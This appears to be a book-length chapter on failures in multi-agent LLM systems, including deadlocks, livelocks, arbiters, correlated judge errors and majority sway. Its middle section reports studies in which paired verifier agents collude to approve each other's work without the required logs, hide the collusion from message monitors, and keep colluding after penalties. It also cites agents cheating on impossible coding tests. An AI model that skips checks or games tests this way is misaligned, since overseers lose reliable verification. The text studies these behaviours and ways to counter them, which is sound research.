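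The main alternative to locking is optimistic concurrency control. Agents work without locks, and when an agent finishes, software checks whether anything the agent read has since changed. If so, the agent starts again. This suits tasks that rarely overlap, but each conflict can waste minutes of work.

Lyu and colleagues compared these methods on ten workloads they designed to produce conflicts. Agents with no coordination were fast but passed only 13% of trials. Standard locking caused 0.81 deadlocks per trial and was only 4% faster than running the agents one after another. Optimistic control was slower than running them one at a time and used 1.83 times as many tokens.

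A system called CoAgent notifies an agent when something that agent has read changes. The agent then judges whether the change matters and redoes only the affected steps. CoAgent was 1.4 times as fast as running agents one at a time, with a success rate within 5% of that approach. It relies on the agents' judgement, but even a cheap model misjudged whether a notification mattered in only 5% of trials. These results come from the developers' own tests, on tasks with unusually many conflicts. All of these methods help less when agents rarely touch the same things.

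For code, giving each agent a private copy of the files can be enough. Yang and colleagues cite CAID, a coding system that scored 63.3% with private copies and 55.5% when agents shared one copy. A single agent scored 57.2%, so the team did better only when the coordination layer gave each agent its own copy.

Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, tried several of these methods on large projects. The company's January 2026 report, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* by Wilson Lin, describes agents that claimed tasks in a shared file protected by a lock. Some held the lock too long or never released it. Others crashed while holding it, tried to acquire a lock they already had, or edited the file without it. Even when the lock worked, twenty agents got through only as much work as two or three.

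Only one agent can hold the lock at a time, so if each agent needs it for a share $s$ of its working time, any number of agents can do at most the work of $1/s$ agents. Output equal to that of two or three agents would mean that each agent needed the lock for a third to a half of its working time. Writing a line to a file takes far less time than that, so the agents were probably reasoning while they held the lock.

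Cursor then switched to optimistic control, which Lin calls simpler and more robust, but the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. The company got better results when planner agents created tasks and worker agents carried them out without coordinating with each other. Lin gives no error rates. Cursor has a commercial interest in reporting success, but little reason to invent failures.

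### Timeouts that end too early

A timeout releases a lock after a fixed period, so a crashed agent can't block the others forever. But a crashed agent and one that is still reasoning can look the same from outside. Suppose locks on the order file expire after two minutes, and the ordering worker needs three. After two minutes, a second ordering worker takes the lock, finds no order in the file and buys forty monitors. A minute later, the first worker finishes and, without detecting that its lock has expired, buys forty more.

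Lengthening the timeout has the same trade-off as lengthening a worker's lease. The harness could instead renew the lock as long as the model keeps producing output. This protects slow workers but also lets an agent stuck in a loop keep its lock indefinitely.

Programmers often handle expired locks by giving each new lock a higher number and having the file system reject any change sent with an older one. This protects the company's files but not the supplier's website, which doesn't check the lock numbers. To prevent a duplicate order there, both workers would also have to send the same order number, and the supplier would have to reject repeats.

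Taking a lock away on purpose causes a similar problem. A database breaks a deadlock by stopping one transaction and undoing its changes. But Lyu and colleagues point out that an agent's changes may already have taken effect in the outside world, and the system may be unable to reverse them. CoAgent therefore requires every tool to register a way to undo an action before taking it. That works for a server setting, but a supplier may refuse to cancel an order.

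### Busy agents that get nowhere

In a livelock, agents keep reacting to each other without making progress. Suppose both purchasing workers notice the deadlock, withdraw their drafts and release their locks. Each then sees that its file is free, locks it and waits for approval again, and this cycle can repeat indefinitely. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025), a thesis, describes a similar loop among robots, in which resolving one deadlock causes another that leads back to the first.

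A livelock can be harder to notice than a deadlock, because the log keeps filling with messages and an inactivity timeout never triggers. Random delays usually solve it. If two workers each pick one of ten waiting periods at random before trying again, they collide again only 10% of the time, and three times in a row only 0.1%. Ordinary software should choose the delays, since two copies of the same model might well pick the same number.

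Discussions can also go in circles. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) gives an example in which three agents answer a maths problem with 17, 17 and 13. After they read each other's reasoning, the majority shifts to 13. Standard agreement protocols for databases prevent such reversals by making a majority decision permanent. Doing the same for agents would guarantee that the discussion ends, but would also stop them from correcting an early mistake.

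Agents can fail to agree even when they have no preference about the outcome. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of such agents to settle on a number. Across hundreds of simulations, agreement was unreliable even without hostile agents, and larger groups did worse. Most failures were timeouts or stalled discussions, and few were agreements on a corrupted value. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) found similar failures in cases where classical theory guarantees that agreement is possible. Adding a conventional algorithm outside the model to filter the agents' proposals restored agreement when every agent could communicate with every other.

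### Someone has to decide

Random delays and filters don't help when agents want incompatible things. Huang and colleagues tested this with three agents planning a cultural festival on behalf of different communities. One wanted a large performance at midday, when another insisted on complete silence. One required visitors to take off their shoes in sacred areas, while another required shoes for safety. A fourth agent summarised the positions after each of ten rounds and scored agreement from 0 to 10, with 8 as the threshold for success.

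When the fourth agent only summarised, scores in two of the three runs stayed near 5. In one of these, the agent that wanted the performance moved it from noon to 11, but the compromise didn't last. The third run scored above 8 at times in the last four rounds, so a summary alone doesn't always leave agents stuck. Huang and colleagues then told the fourth agent to suggest compromises as well, such as a safer floor in place of the shoe rule. Scores in all three runs rose quickly and were mostly between 9 and 10.

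Huang and colleagues call this failure "non-convergence without an arbitrator", but the agent that ended the disputes was a mediator with no power to impose a decision. The experiment supports adding an agent that makes proposals, but it doesn't show that anyone needs the power to decide. The evidence is also weak, because each condition had only three runs and the mediator scored the agreement on its own proposals. An independent judge might have given lower scores.

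Some disputes have no acceptable compromise, and in others a quote may expire before the agents find one. An arbiter with the power to decide can guarantee that a dispute ends. In the purchasing workflow, the manager has this power after three rejections. But if the manager crashes, every dispute has to wait for it, and if it decides wrongly, the other agents have to act on the mistake. They may also defer to the manager when the evidence contradicts it. The manager can also become part of a deadlock, for instance if it asks the ordering worker to explain the order while that worker is waiting for the manager's decision.

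Replacing a faulty leader delays decisions. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) describes systems in which one agent leads each round and the others vote on its answer. If the leader is faulty, the group starts again with a new one. If a third of the agents are faulty and each round's leader is chosen at random, a decision takes 1.5 rounds on average, and about 4% of decisions take more than three. A mediocre leader may do more harm, because the others may accept its answer when better ones were available. The paper proposes having several evaluators score all the answers at once, which removes the single point of failure but works only if most evaluators are honest.

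Even a reliable arbiter can become a bottleneck if every change needs its approval. Suppose the manager can handle $\mu$ requests an hour and $\lambda$ arrive. If arrivals and handling times vary randomly, the average time to a decision is $1/(\mu-\lambda)$ hours, by a standard result from queueing theory. With a capacity of ten requests an hour, that is 30 minutes when eight arrive and two hours when 9.5 arrive. At ten or more, the queue grows without limit. Workers that keep their locks while they queue also delay any agent that needs those locks, and an overloaded human approver may start approving requests without reading them.

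A company can shorten the queue by requiring approval only for large or unusual orders, though some mistakes in small orders will then get through. Cursor removed an approver entirely, an integrator agent it had added to control quality and resolve conflicts between the coding agents' changes. Lin reports that the integrator created more bottlenecks than it solved, and that the coding agents could already handle conflicts themselves. He doesn't say how many bad changes the integrator had been catching.

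## Agents that check each other's work and agree to skip the check

Agents can skip checks even when they aren't overloaded, if the check can't be done as the rules require and approving is rewarded more than rejecting. Xinrui Shi, Yanzhe Zhang and Diyi Yang studied this in *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (2026). Their agents had to reject any work whose full record they hadn't received, and the record was always too long to send. Nearly all pairs of agents ended up approving each other's work anyway.

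### A log that doesn't fit

Two agents play ten episodes. Each episode goes like this:

1. Each agent solves its own task, such as deciding whether a Python function has a bug or finding an answer in a database. Software keeps a raw log of the agent's tool calls.
2. The agents exchange five rounds of messages of up to 200 characters each.
3. Each agent accepts or rejects the other's work. The rule allows an agent to accept only on the basis of its peer's complete log, with nothing shortened or summarised.
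4. Both agents learn how many points they earned and whether each verdict was right. They write private reflections and carry their memory into the next episode.

Five rounds carry about 1,000 characters, while the average log had 5,289, according to a news report on the study in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita. The complete log therefore never arrives, so the rule allows only a rejection.

But the reward doesn't depend on the log. A verdict earns 10 points if it matches the truth about the peer's work. If the peer is right with probability $p$, accepting without the log earns $10p$ points on average and rejecting earns $10(1-p)$. When peers are right 90% of the time, accepting earns an average of 9 points, while rejecting, as the rule requires, earns 1.

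Each agent receives the points for both verdicts, so two obedient agents average 2 points per episode, while two that accept everything average 18. Switching from obeying to accepting everything adds 8 points to an agent's average, whatever its peer does. Neither agent gains by returning to the rule, so the arrangement lasts without any agreement, unlike price fixing, where each seller can gain by undercutting the other.

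An obvious fix is to punish agents for accepting faulty work. Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *PROVE*, calculated how large the punishment would have to be. Suppose a right verdict earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and accepting faulty work costs an extra $\lambda$. Accepting without the log still pays better unless

$$\lambda \geq \frac{4p-2}{1-p}.$$

That is about 11 points when peers are right 87% of the time, 16 at 90% and 196 at 99%. A fixed penalty that works today may therefore stop working when the company switches to a more accurate model.

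### How collusion starts

Shi and colleagues call an episode collusive if both agents accept. Rzeczpospolita reports that collusion appeared in 94% of runs across ten models, and that 66% of all episodes were collusive. Collusion became the norm in 79% of runs, meaning that, starting no later than the sixth episode, the pair went back to following the rule at most once.

When Luo and colleagues rescored the published runs on ten of the task sequences, Gemini 3.7 Flash colluded in 85% of episodes, Claude Opus 4.6 in 82% and Gemma 4 31B in 14%. The payoff can't explain Gemma's lower rate, because Gemma solved slightly more of its tasks than Gemini did (86% compared with 83.5%), so its agents had at least as much to gain from colluding.

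Collusion began in three ways, according to the paper. Gemini 3.7 Flash agents openly agreed to accept each other's work in 90% of trials. With GPT-5.6 Luna, one agent most often (62.5%) accepted first and earned the reward, and the other then followed. With Claude Opus 4.6, both agents usually (68%) dropped the rule in parallel without discussing it. A monitor that searches messages for a deal would therefore catch most of Gemini's collusion but miss most of Claude's.

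The private reflections give more warning. Luo and colleagues found that 98 of 100 Qwen3.6 agents wrote a reflection that loosened the rule before they first accepted without the log. Agents that had been rejecting switched to accepting in 63.8% of cases after such a reflection, and in 11.4% after any other reflection. This doesn't prove that the reflections caused the switch, since the same feedback could have caused both.

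Points alone don't explain the switch either. The newspaper reports that collusion by Gemini 3.7 Flash fell from 72% to zero when Shi and colleagues rewarded agents simply for accepting. If the agents had only been maximising points, collusion should have risen, because every acceptance now earned a reward. The newspaper interprets this as a sign that the agents broke the rule only when they could justify doing so by the goal of judging the work correctly. Another possibility is that a reward for accepting anything looked suspicious.

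### What keeps it going

Once an operator notices collusion, the natural responses are to stop the reward, punish the agents, replace one of them or erase their memory. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested all four on a variant of the game with two rounds of messages and only code-checking tasks. The models were GPT-6-Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite.

Each pair played until both agents had accepted in two episodes. Cahyono then saved the pair's history and resumed from it many times, changing one thing each time. This is close to the counterfactual test for introduced failures, because every change is tested from the same history. There were 15 histories per model and 1,325 runs, including side experiments. The table shows how often both agents accepted in the next four or five episodes.

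| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops with notice | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| 10-point penalty, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| 10-point penalty with audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| One agent replaced, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One agent replaced, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
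| Both memories wiped, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both memories wiped, reward continues | 12% | 79% | 16% |

Stopping the reward did little to reduce collusion. Even GPT-6-Luna's drop to 56% isn't statistically clear, because collusion fell in only 8 of its 15 histories. Pairs that had never received a reward didn't collude in any of their 450 episodes, so in this game an unsatisfiable rule wasn't enough to start collusion without a reward that favoured breaking the rule.

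Replacing one agent appears to stop collusion in the table only because collusion requires both agents. When the reward was stopped, the newcomer never accepted without the log, but its experienced partner still did so in 73% of verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99% with DeepSeek and 56% with Gemini. When the reward continued, the newcomer soon learned to do the same. GPT-6-Luna pairs were colluding again within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs where the newcomer was a different model.

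Deleting both the past messages and the private reflections from the agents' memory ended collusion in every history if the reward had also stopped. Deleting only one was unreliable. Deleting the messages ended collusion for GPT-6-Luna and cut Gemini's rate to 45%, although Gemini pairs that had made an explicit agreement still colluded at a rate of 96%, perhaps because they had restated the agreement elsewhere in memory. DeepSeek's rate stayed near 100% whichever one Cahyono deleted. Deleting the reflections made little difference to any model, so collusion doesn't need them to continue, though they may help it start.

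A small test suggests collusion may fade by itself when agents have short memories. Five GPT-6-Luna pairs that remembered only their last five episodes stopped colluding within four episodes of the reward ending. Pairs with full memories were still colluding in 72% of episodes after ten. Unrewarded episodes apparently didn't sustain the habit, even when both agents had accepted.

These rates probably overstate how persistent collusion is in general, because Cahyono saved only pairs that started colluding within ten episodes. The task also matters. In five GPT-6-Luna histories that involved database searches instead of code, telling the agents that the reward had stopped reduced collusion to 1 episode in 25.

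### Why repair worked and penalties mostly didn't

In another intervention, Cahyono told the agents that the character limit no longer applied, planted faults in one agent's work and counted how often the other agent accepted it. Agents with a history of collusion accepted the faulty work in 2 of 135 cases, and agents with wiped memories never did.

The repair worked at once because it removed the conflict between the rule and the reward. An agent that can read the log can usually tell good work from bad, so following the rule now earns close to 10 points per verdict, slightly more than accepting everything. The agents also had little to unlearn, since they had learned to make do with a summary but not to ignore a complete log.

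The penalty left the conflict in place. If only the agent that accepts pays the 10 points, as the audit message implies, the average points per episode with peers that are right 90% of the time are as follows:

| | Peer accepts | Peer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent accepts | 8 | 0 |
| Agent rejects | 10 | 2 |

An agent now gains 2 points by rejecting, whatever its peer does. But if both agents reject, each gets 2 points instead of the 8 they would get if neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which obeying the rule counts as defecting. The penalty therefore gives each agent a small incentive to obey the rule, but a larger one to agree with its peer to break it.

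An unexplained deduction also leaves agents to guess what they did wrong. After the audit message named the violation, GPT-6-Luna's collusion fell in all 15 histories, but the other two models mostly kept colluding. They might have responded to a much larger penalty, or to more than four episodes of it, but Cahyono didn't test either.

The evidence for repair is also incomplete. Cahyono's settings list the delivery of the log as scripted, which suggests that software sent it for the agent. If so, the experiment shows that agents use a log they receive, but not that they would send one.

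Luo and colleagues tested a wide channel in which the agents had to send the logs themselves. With the untrained Qwen3.6-27B, only half of the logs arrived complete, and agents accepted without a complete log in 47.5% of verdicts. The completeness check was strict, but the figure was still 35% under a looser check that ignores formatting. Qwen3.6-27B is a different model from Cahyono's three, so the studies don't contradict each other. Still, a company that widens the channel should also have software deliver the log.

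### Training agents to hold out for the log

Luo and colleagues left the game's reward, memory and narrow channel as they were and trained the model instead. The agents still see the usual points, but the training uses a separate score for each verdict:

| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log arrived, work correct | +1 | −1 |
| Complete log arrived, work faulty | −1 | +1 |
| No complete log | −1 | 0 |

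An agent without the log always scores higher by rejecting the work, however good its peer is, so nobody has to adjust a penalty as models improve. The training also includes games with a wide channel, where agents can score more by obtaining the log and judging the work correctly than by rejecting everything.

The method, PROVE, gives separate credit to each step an agent takes. A message gets the average score of both verdicts, and a reflection gets the score of the agent's next verdict, which it influences. The agent's steps on its own task count as good if it solves the task. Credit for task steps matters because the same model is both worker and reviewer. After four rounds of training, task success was 86.7% with this credit and 80.8% when Luo and colleagues left it out.

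After training on 192 games of six episodes each, Qwen3.6-27B was tested on ten new task sequences of ten episodes each. Collusion fell from 65% of episodes to 1%, or one episode out of 100. Individual acceptances without the log fell from 72.5% of verdicts to 5.5%. Task success stayed about the same, at 86.5% compared with 87.0%.

The trained agents rejected more often than the untrained agents, so they were told more than three times as often that a rejection had been wrong. After this misleading feedback, they wrote a reflection that loosened the rule in 32% of cases, compared with 78% for the untrained agents. After such a reflection, they accepted without the log in 9% of cases, compared with 72%.

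The training also worked with a reworded rule, with messages of 100 or 400 characters, and with an untrained partner. A trained agent accepted an untrained partner's work without the log in 8.5% of verdicts. The partner didn't improve and accepted the trained agent's work without the log in 69% of verdicts. Training one of two agents therefore prevents most mutual acceptance, but the untrained agent's half of the checks remains unreliable.

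The improvement was smaller with a wide channel. Trained agents still accepted without a complete log in 33% of verdicts as measured by the strict check, and 21% by the looser one. In some of these cases, the log was nearly complete.

Luo and colleagues tested only one model and one kind of rule, so it isn't known whether an agent trained this way would insist on other checks, for example a second signature before a payment. The method also needs software that can detect whether the required evidence has arrived. A company with such software could use it to block any acceptance without a log, without training the agent. Training is more useful if the software is available only during training, or as a second safeguard. Either way, the evidence has to be hard to forge, and Luo and colleagues suggest signed tool outputs or logs that agents can add to but not edit.

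### A sensible response to an impossible rule?

The agents arguably did the right thing, because the rule required evidence that could not arrive, most of the work was correct, and rejecting correct work helps nobody. Cahyono partly agrees, and considers accepting summaries a reasonable adaptation to a rule that agents cannot follow, but finds it harder to justify that they continued after hearing that the reward had stopped.

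Side experiments with GPT-6-Luna support this milder view, because the agents' misconduct was limited to the rule they couldn't satisfy. When an auditor asked colluding agents whether the log had arrived, they answered truthfully all 60 times, although their partner lost 10 points as a result. When their partner had admitted that its work might be wrong, they accepted it in only 2 of 27 cases. When Cahyono replaced the rule with one that required only the last line of the test output, the agents usually sent that line and never accepted work without it.

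But the agents could have followed the rule by rejecting. Their instructions were to maximise the reward "while complying with the current verdict policy", so the reward didn't entitle them to break it. Models also differ in how often they break a rule that blocks their task. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave single agents office tasks that they couldn't complete without breaking a rule in an internal document. When the software urged them to finish, violation rates ranged from 1.0% for GLM 5.3 to 89.7% for gpt-oss-120b.

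The argument also wrongly equates an accurate verdict with a checked one. The next table breaks down the verdicts that Luo and colleagues' agents gave when the log couldn't arrive. The figures for correct work and for accuracy follow from their other results.

| Share of verdicts | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Correct work accepted | 62.0% | 5.0% |
| Correct work rejected | 25.0% | 82.0% |
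| Faulty work accepted | 10.5% | 0.5% |
| Faulty work rejected | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| Verdict accurate | 64.5% | 17.5% |

Measured by accuracy, the training failed badly. If these agents were verifiers in the purchasing workflow, they would block most good orders, and the office would open without monitors. When a rule is impossible to follow, enforcing it more strictly only makes verifiers reject good orders instead of approving orders they haven't read.

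But the untrained agents' approvals were no evidence that the work was good. About 14.5% of the work they accepted was faulty, compared with 13% of all the work. Without a verifier, the company would have accepted work of about the same quality and known that nobody had checked it. The verdicts were mostly accurate only because the workers were mostly right. If the workers got worse, for example after a faulty software update, the approvals would continue and nothing unusual would appear in the log.

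In auditing, whether the check was adequate is a separate question from whether the accounts are right. The PCAOB, which inspects auditors in the United States, notes that a deficiency in an audit doesn't necessarily mean the company's accounts are materially misstated. An auditor who signs without enough evidence can still be right, but investors have lost the assurance the audit was meant to provide.

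People also respond to impossible rules with false records. Wong and Gerras (2015) found in *Lying to Ourselves* that the US Army itself encouraged much of the dishonesty among its members. They write that the army is quick to pass down requirements, whether or not units can comply with all of them. The agents in Cahyono's side experiment did at least admit what they had skipped when asked. An operator could therefore recover some of the lost information by asking after each acceptance whether the log arrived, though only one model has shown this honesty, and only in a small test.

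It would be better to give reviewing agents a third verdict, "unable to verify", so that they could report missing evidence without calling the work wrong. The game only let them accept or reject. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents abstain when they should, an agent given irreconcilable requirements should similarly point out the contradiction and ask for clarification.

Some evidence suggests that agents would use an option to flag a problem instead of cheating. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave coding agents tests that contradicted their instructions, so they could pass only by cheating. Allowing them to stop and flag the task for a human reduced cheating from 54% to 9% with GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% with o3. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. All these models are now old, and they worked alone, without a partner whose points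 depended on their verdict.

The reward would still have to change. With peers that are right 90% of the time, "unable to verify" would need to earn more than 9 points to compete with blind acceptance, unless acceptances without a log earned nothing. If the log never fits, every order gets flagged, and the company's employees have to deal with them all. The company therefore still has to repair the channel or write a rule that agents can follow. A rule could ask for only the last line of the test output, which fits into 200 characters but is much easier to invent than a complete log.

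## Panels, votes and judges that share the same errors

Even a verifier that reads every order will sometimes reach the wrong verdict. A company can guard against this with a panel of verifiers that decides each order by majority vote. The mathematical case for panels is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose an odd number of judges vote on a question with one right answer. If each is right with the same probability above one half, and their errors are independent, the majority is right more often than any single judge, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows.

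Judges with a good average record can still be right less than half the time on a particular kind of order, such as one whose quote has a confusing tax line. A majority vote then makes their verdicts worse. If each of three independent judges is right 40% of the time on such orders, the majority is right only 35% of the time.

### Three judges with the same record

Suppose each of three judges errs 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

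$$3(0.1)^2(0.9) + (0.1)^3 = 0.028,$$

or 2.8%. If the judges are identical, they all err on the same orders, and the majority is wrong 10% of the time. Now suppose the judges share one draw on a random half of the orders, so that all three are right or wrong together, and err independently on the rest. The majority is then wrong with probability $0.5(0.1) + 0.5(0.028)$, or 6.4%. Five such judges err 5.4% of the time, and no panel of any size gets below 5%.

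Three identical verifiers let through the same bad orders as one, so the panel adds no errors. As with approvals that nobody checked, the harm comes from relying on the panel, and a unanimous verdict is the most misleading. If each judge wrongly approves 10% of bad orders, three independent judges will all approve one bad order in a thousand. If the judges instead share a single verdict on half the orders and decide independently on the rest, they will all approve about one in twenty. A company that assumes independence and skips its own review after a unanimous approval would let through about 50 times as many bad orders as it expected.

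### How alike the mistakes are

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far language models share mistakes. They started from an existing statistic called error consistency:

$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected from independent models with the same accuracies. The correction is needed because accurate models often match by chance. Two independent models with 90% accuracy match on 82% of questions. If they share half their draws, as in the example above, they match on 91%, and $k$ is 0.5.

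Their own measure, CAPA, keeps this form but changes what counts as agreement. Two different wrong answers now count as a disagreement. CAPA also uses the probability that each model gives to each option, so a model that barely prefers an answer doesn't count as fully agreeing with one that is certain of it. For a multiple-choice question, the observed agreement is

$$\sum_i p_1(o_i)\,p_2(o_i),$$

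averaged over all questions, where $p_1(o_i)$ and $p_2(o_i)$ are the two models' probabilities for option $o_i$. The expected agreement comes from independent models that give the right option the same average probability as the real ones and spread the rest evenly. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than independent ones would, and higher scores mean that their mistakes overlap more.

The researchers measured how similar 39 models were to nine judge models, using their multiple-choice answers to 8,707 hard questions. The judges then marked free-text answers to the same questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this, because a weak model both resembles a strong judge less and deserves lower marks. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation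 was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, the judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, Llama scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model scored 41%.

Earlier studies found that judges favour their own outputs, so some public rankings exclude the judge's own model. Goel and colleagues show that this isn't enough, because judges also favour other models that resemble them. A judge that shares an error with the model it is marking will accept the wrong answer however it is worded. In the purchasing workflow, a verifier that misreads tax lines the same way the ordering worker does would approve the worker's mistake.

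They also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. The models they tested are now old, so the size of the effect today is unclear. Better models may still make better panels because they make fewer mistakes. For example, three identical judges that err 2% of the time beat three independent ones that err 10% of the time.

### Seven analysts with one source

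Agents can also come to share an error by talking to each other. Huang and colleagues simulated a dispute about a new smartphone that overheats and drains its battery. Analyst agents read customer reviews and recommended slowing down the processor. Engineer agents read diagnostic logs, found a software bug and correctly recommended a patch. Ten agents argued for five rounds, and a moderator chose a plan. The experiment varied which side had seven agents and which plan the moderator favoured at the start.

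| Majority | Moderator's first preference | Runs that ended with the wrong plan |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts (wrong) | Slow the processor (wrong) | 2 of 4 |
| Analysts (wrong) | Patch (right) | 4 of 4 |
| Engineers (right) | Slow the processor (wrong) | 1 of 4 |
| Engineers (right) | Patch (right) | 0 of 4 |

The moderator adopted the majority's plan in all four runs where it began with the right plan and the majority was wrong, and in three of the four where it began with the wrong plan and the majority was right. The wrong plan won six of eight runs with an analyst majority and one of eight with an engineer majority. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 4% of the time, but four runs per condition are too few for finer comparisons.

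Huang and colleagues call this majority sway. Condorcet's theorem supports following the majority when the votes are independent. But the seven analysts all relied on the same reviews, about 80% of which mentioned battery or heat problems, so their votes amounted to one piece of evidence counted seven times. A moderator that counted sources instead of agents would have counted one set of reviews against one set of logs.

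Their other majority experiment is weaker evidence. Seven fast agents and three careful ones assessed a false story about a revolutionary battery. Popular outlets had spread the story, but the scientists behind it had withdrawn their paper because they couldn't reliably reproduce key data. A summary agent gave the final verdict and called the story true in six of ten runs. Huang and colleagues suggest that it conformed to a false majority. Their detailed records don't fit this explanation well, because in four of those six runs most of the agents' judgments were that the story was fake. A simple count of judgments would have been right in six runs, wrong in three and tied in one, while the summary agent was right in four. The summary agent may have given too much weight to the fame and popularity of the sources.

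### A label that overrides the evidence

In a third experiment, five agents planned treatment for a patient with severe pneumonia, each passing its work to the next. The first added risk scores, and the second recommended the drug combination in the clinical guidelines. The third played a senior clinician with strong biases and recommended a single antibiotic. An auditor then checked the case, and the last agent wrote the final plan.

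In ten runs, the auditor and the last agent were told nothing about the clinician's standing, and the final plan always followed the guidelines. In ten more runs, their instructions described the clinician as highly experienced but warned that authorities can be wrong, and the final plan followed the clinician every time. By the counterfactual test, the description of the clinician as highly experienced introduced all ten errors.

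The gap is far too large to be chance, but all 20 runs used the same patient, so the result may not hold for other cases. The auditor was also a weak safeguard, because its instructions limited it to allergies, dosages and similar checks. Deferring to an experienced colleague is often sensible, but it is dangerous here because a designer can make an agent an authority with one line of text, even if the agent has no record of good decisions. A company might do this by accident by naming a purchasing agent "senior buyer".

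### What discussion repairs and what it spreads

These experiments were built to produce errors, so they can't show whether discussion usually helps. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran 7,300 tasks, mostly with three, five or seven agents. In the standard format, agents first answered alone. They then read each other's answers, reasons and stated confidence, and could revise their own answers over up to four more rounds. If they still disagreed, a moderator chose the answer.

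The researchers built a taxonomy of six failure categories from 3,211 debates that lasted more than one round and ended with a wrong answer. The table compares failed debates with 500 successful ones on the same six non-coding question sets. One debate can appear in several rows.

| Category | Example | Failed debates | Successful debates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery | Agents keep a wrong interpretation after a correction | 94% | 37% |
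| Consensus | Agents agree before checking the answer | 93% | 51% |
| Coordination | A moderator leaves a conflict unresolved | 53% | 14% |
| Tool or evidence use | Agents ignore a search result | 38% | 39% |
| Reasoning | Agents misread the question | 35% | 35% |
| Communication | Agents barely challenge weak reasoning | 18% | 35% |

Pitre and colleagues conclude that successful groups make mistakes similar to those of failed groups but recover from them. The table probably exaggerates this difference. The failed debates were labelled by a model whose prompt presupposed a failure, while the successful debates were labelled without knowledge of the outcome. Also, a group that ends with a wrong answer has, almost by definition, failed to recover.

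The answers are better evidence because they don't depend on these labels. Adding up the published shares gives the accuracy of the majority answer before discussion and of the final answer.

| Question set | First majority right | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medicine) | 7.2% | 63.0% |
| HotpotQA (linked facts) | 41.3% | 61.3% |
| MuSiQue (linked facts) | 21.1% | 35.6% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 54.3% | 66.0% |
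| FinQA (finance) | 36.8% | 47.7% |
| Ethics | 70.5% | 61.5% |
| All | 38.7% | 55.8% |

Discussion helped on five of the six sets. Overall, the majority went from wrong to right in 20.7% of debates, stayed wrong in 40.6%, and went from right to wrong in only 3.6%. The medical set inflates the average. Its first majority was right 7% of the time, which is worse than guessing, so many agents had probably given no answer at first. The other four sets that improved still gained between 11 and 20 percentage points. On the ethics questions, discussion turned a right majority wrong in 12.3% of debates and a wrong one right in 3.3%, perhaps because the agents had little evidence to check their opinions against.

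False consensus is agreement that comes from shared errors or social influence instead of independent evidence, and the debates contain both kinds. Groups that agreed in the first round were wrong 18% of the time, and social influence can't explain their agreement because the agents hadn't yet seen each other's answers. In longer debates, errors were most common in the second round, just after the agents had read each other's answers. Groups that agreed too early were later 1.6 times as likely as comparable groups to ignore a correction and 2.8 times as likely to ignore a tool's result. This doesn't prove that early agreement was the cause, since a hard question could lead a group both to agree too early and to ignore later evidence.

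Larger groups were less likely to adopt a correct minority's answer. With seven agents instead of three, a correct minority lost in more debates (17.7% versus 11.4%) and won over a wrong majority in fewer (2.5% versus 7.9%). Wrong majorities still reached the right answer about as often in large groups as in small ones. In most of these cases, apparently no agent had started with the right answer, so it must have come from new reasoning or evidence.

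Giving more weight to confident agents would be risky, because agents' stated confidence rose by an average of 10.5 points in debates that ended with a wrong answer and 5.5 points in those that ended with a right one.

### When a false vote pays

The agents discussed so far have had no reason to hide their views, but agents that want different outcomes may. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s, applies to voting rules that use voters' rankings to choose one winner without using chance. If at least three options can win and voters may rank them in any order, either one voter always decides the result or a voter can sometimes get a better result by misreporting its ranking.

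Suppose three purchasing agents choose between suppliers A, B and C. Each votes for one supplier, and a tie goes to A, the cheapest.

| Agent | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sourcing worker | A | B | C |
| Ordering worker | B | C | A |
| Verifier | C | B | A |

If all three vote honestly, each supplier gets one vote and A wins. A is the verifier's last choice, so the verifier does better to vote for B, which then wins by two votes to one. The ordering worker could vote for C for the same reason. If both switch at once, each supplier again gets one vote, and A wins even though both agents like it least.

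The theorem doesn't apply to a single vote between two options. If verifiers accept or reject an order by majority vote, and their preferences depend only on the result, none of them can gain by voting against its preference. A verifier may gain by doing so if the company splits a choice among three suppliers into a series of two-option votes, because an early vote affects which suppliers remain.

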